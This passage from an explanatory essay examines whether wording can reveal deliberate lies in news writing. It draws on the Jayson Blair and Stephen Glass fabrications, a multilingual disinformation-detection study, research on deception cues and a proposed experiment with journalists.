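The collection can't test the claim about errors. Two of the real articles had published corrections, but only for misspellings. Blair's earlier work is not a reliable source of more serious honest mistakes. He wrote over 600 articles for the paper, and his editors had complained about his high correction rate, but the investigators only spot-checked those articles, and it is hard to be confident that any mistake by a reporter like Blair was honest.

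### A second fabricator

Stephen Glass invented people and events for the American magazine *The New Republic* in the 1990s. Smith (2026), in *Lying in print*, compared 12 of his fabricated articles with 11 that investigators had verified. Smith left out articles whose only fault was plagiarism, selective quotation or a minor factual error, so the fabricated group is less mixed than Blair's. But without the articles that were merely in error, Smith, like Grieve and Woodfield, couldn't compare lies with honest mistakes.

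Glass's fabrications were grammatically similar to Blair's. Nouns made up 24.9 per cent of his fabricated text and 26.8 per cent of his verified text, while pronouns made up 5.5 per cent of the fabricated text and 4.7 per cent of the verified text. This is some evidence that the difference in density isn't peculiar to Blair. But Glass's fabricated articles averaged more than twice the length of his verified ones. Long magazine stories tend to follow characters through scenes, and that alone could explain why they had more pronouns and fewer nouns.

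The two studies disagree about whether writers sound more confident when they lie. Smith thinks Glass sounded more confident when he made things up. Glass used words such as "no" and "not" about 122 times per 10,000 words in the fabricated articles and 91 times in the verified ones, often to rule out other views. In one fabricated article, he complained that a report contained "no evidence" for a claim and no quotation from any union representative.

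Part of the disagreement is about how to interpret one kind of word. Both men used more "downtoners" (words that limit a claim, such as "almost" and "only") when they were fabricating. Grieve and Woodfield treat these as signs of doubt. Smith, whose list includes "just", thinks such words helped Glass to sound sincere and steer his readers. Someone who didn't already know which articles were fabricated would struggle to choose between these readings.

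### Markers of deception in three languages

Pérez-Montero, Gargova and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Deception in Disinformation Across Languages*, looked for a linguistic "imprint" of deception in 480 news articles, 160 each in English, Spanish and Bulgarian. Half of the articles in each language were labeled "deceptive". The researchers measured 59 markers, including nouns, verb tenses, named people and readability, and grouped some of them under headings such as "doubt" (questions and conditional verbs) and "distancing" (the passive and the third person). They then trained programs to predict the labels from these markers and from the words in the articles.

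The best programs had F1 scores of 0.88 for English, 0.82 for Spanish and 0.73 for Bulgarian. F1, which MALINT's developers also used, combines precision (the share of a program's accusations that match the labels) with recall (the share of the articles labelled deceptive that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The published scores are consistent with a test on 32 articles in each language, 16 of them deceptive. If so, the best Spanish program caught 14 of the 16 deceptive articles, a recall of 0.88. It also flagged 4 real articles, so 14 of the 18 articles it flagged were deceptive, a precision of 0.78. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.82.

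A program that called every article deceptive would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so 0.73 for Bulgarian is only slightly better than no skill. The best English and Bulgarian programs differ by five correct answers on 32 test articles. The researchers also tried 36 combinations of program and markers in each language and published only the best ones, which tends to make results look better than they would on new articles.

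The labels are a bigger problem. Pérez-Montero and colleagues adopt a definition of deceptive disinformation as intended to mislead, but the people who supplied the labels had mostly been judging something other than intent.

- **English:** The articles come from collections built on the work of two fact-checking sites, PolitiFact and GossipCop, which covers celebrity news. "Deceptive" means that a fact-checker found the story false.
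- **Spanish:** About half come from two earlier datasets and the researchers chose the rest. One of those datasets used Bonet-Jover's reliability labels, and the other relied on where a story had appeared or which site had debunked it.
- **Bulgarian:** Journalism students labelled articles for a collection of disinformation and clickbait, which includes "interesting facts" and household tips.

The Harwick story with the careless clerk could have entered the English set as "deceptive" if PolitiFact had checked it, so the study can't separate lying from error. Some of the Spanish labels are also circular, because annotators assigned them based on how an article was written. A program that finds stylistic differences between the two groups may only be detecting the criteria in the annotators' guidelines.

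Pérez-Montero and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling methods differ and may add noise, but still suggest that the markers reflect liars' mental effort and emotional distance. Nobody knows how many of these writers were lying, so the data do not support this explanation.

### How strong are signs of lying in general?

Psychologists have several theories about why lies should sound different. Inventing a story takes effort, which might make it shorter and simpler. Liars may also avoid "I" to distance themselves from what they say, or leave out details that someone could check. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, list the signs that these theories predict. Blair's and Glass's writing showed only some of these signs.

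| Expected in lies | Blair's fabricated articles | Glass's fabricated articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer words | More | More |
| More third-person pronouns | More | More |
| More negation | About the same | More |
| More intensifying words | More | About the same |

The signs may also vary between cultures. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less often, while those from collectivist cultures used it more. This is a reason to be cautious about lists of deception markers such as the one by TRACES, the Bulgarian disinformation project. Its 97 detailed categories come mostly from work on English.

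In *Cues to deception* (2003), DePaulo and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues to lying, including speech and behaviour as well as wording. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and told less compelling stories, but many cues had little or no link with lying. A later set of meta-analyses, *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, and described the real differences in behaviour between liars and truth tellers as "minute at best".

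Even the larger effects in this research may be exaggerated. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to show how small studies and a preference for publishing positive results could have greatly inflated them. The studies of Blair and Glass may have the same problem, since each covers one man and a few dozen articles.

News could be an exception, because a reporter who lies in print risks their career. In *Cues to deception*, the signs of lying were stronger when people had more reason to succeed, especially if their self-image was at stake, and when they were lying about something they had done wrong. But a reporter can revise an article before anyone reads it, and an editor will then remove some of its oddities.

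### Testing belief separately from fact

Velutharambath and colleagues came closer to separating lies from errors. They asked people to write arguments for particular statements and to report what they believed. They counted an argument as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, whether or not the statement was true. The researchers collected one set of German arguments this way. For a second German set and an English one, they asked about beliefs before and after people wrote, in case writing had changed their opinions.

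The usual signs of lying had almost no connection with these labels in any of the three sets. Programs that did well on older collections of lies did little better than chance on these sets. The researchers conclude that the earlier successes probably came from accidental features of how people collected the texts. An earlier paper on the German data, *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (2024), similarly cites experiments in which a detector trained on one kind of deceptive text worked poorly on others.

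Large language models also performed near chance. They called most of the arguments truthful, and bigger models did the same. When prompted to reason step by step, they leaned towards calling arguments deceptive instead. Their explanations show that they often took factual accuracy or a personal opinion as a sign of honesty. Much stronger models have appeared since, but a model that only gets better at checking facts would still not be judging whether the writer is honest.

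These results count against the idea that disbelief leaves detectable traces in a text. They are weaker evidence against Grieve and Woodfield's argument, because everyone in the study had the same task, to write persuasively, while honest and lying reporters have different aims. The participants also had little to lose, and some may have treated the task as a debating exercise. They wrote arguments, which may not resemble news reports.

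### An experiment that could decide the question

A better test would have the same reporters write accurate stories, honest errors and lies, all in the same kind of article. Researchers could recruit 40 working journalists and give each of them notes on four safety inspections. Two sets of notes would be accurate, and two would contain a wrong result that the journalist could not detect. Each journalist would honestly report one inspection with accurate notes and one with wrong notes. For the other two, the journalist would report the opposite of what the notes said and try to convince a panel of readers, and would be paid for succeeding.

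| | The notes are accurate | The notes contain a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The journalist follows the notes | True and honest | False and honest |
| The journalist contradicts the notes | False and dishonest | True and dishonest |

If Grieve and Woodfield are right, the dishonest reports will differ in style from the honest ones, but accidental mistakes will not affect style. The reports in the bottom right-hand corner are especially useful because a program that detects lying should flag them even though a fact-checker would rate them true.

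All the journalists would need equally detailed notes and the same amount of time, so that haste and missing information couldn't explain the results as they might in Blair's case. The researchers would also have to vary which inspections people lied about, and test any program on journalists whose work it had not trained on. They could add a version in which journalists deceive readers only by leaving something out. Style would probably help least there, because every sentence could come straight from the notes.

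Journalists who lie because a researcher asked them to may not write like Blair, who was afraid of being caught. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the comparison, using real articles by known fabricators and mistakes that are documented to be honest. A source's email containing the wrong figure would be good evidence of an honest mistake, if the reporter had no reason to doubt the figure.

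Suppose this worked, and a program could flag 80 per cent of lies but also wrongly flagged 20 per cent of honest errors. In the earlier example of a local newspaper, 80 of its 278 false stories were deceptive. The program would flag 64 of those and about 40 of the 198 honest errors. A flagged story would then have about a 62 per cent chance of being deceptive, compared with 29 per cent for false stories in general. An editor could reasonably ask to see the reporter's notes on that basis, but it would still be wrong to print an accusation.
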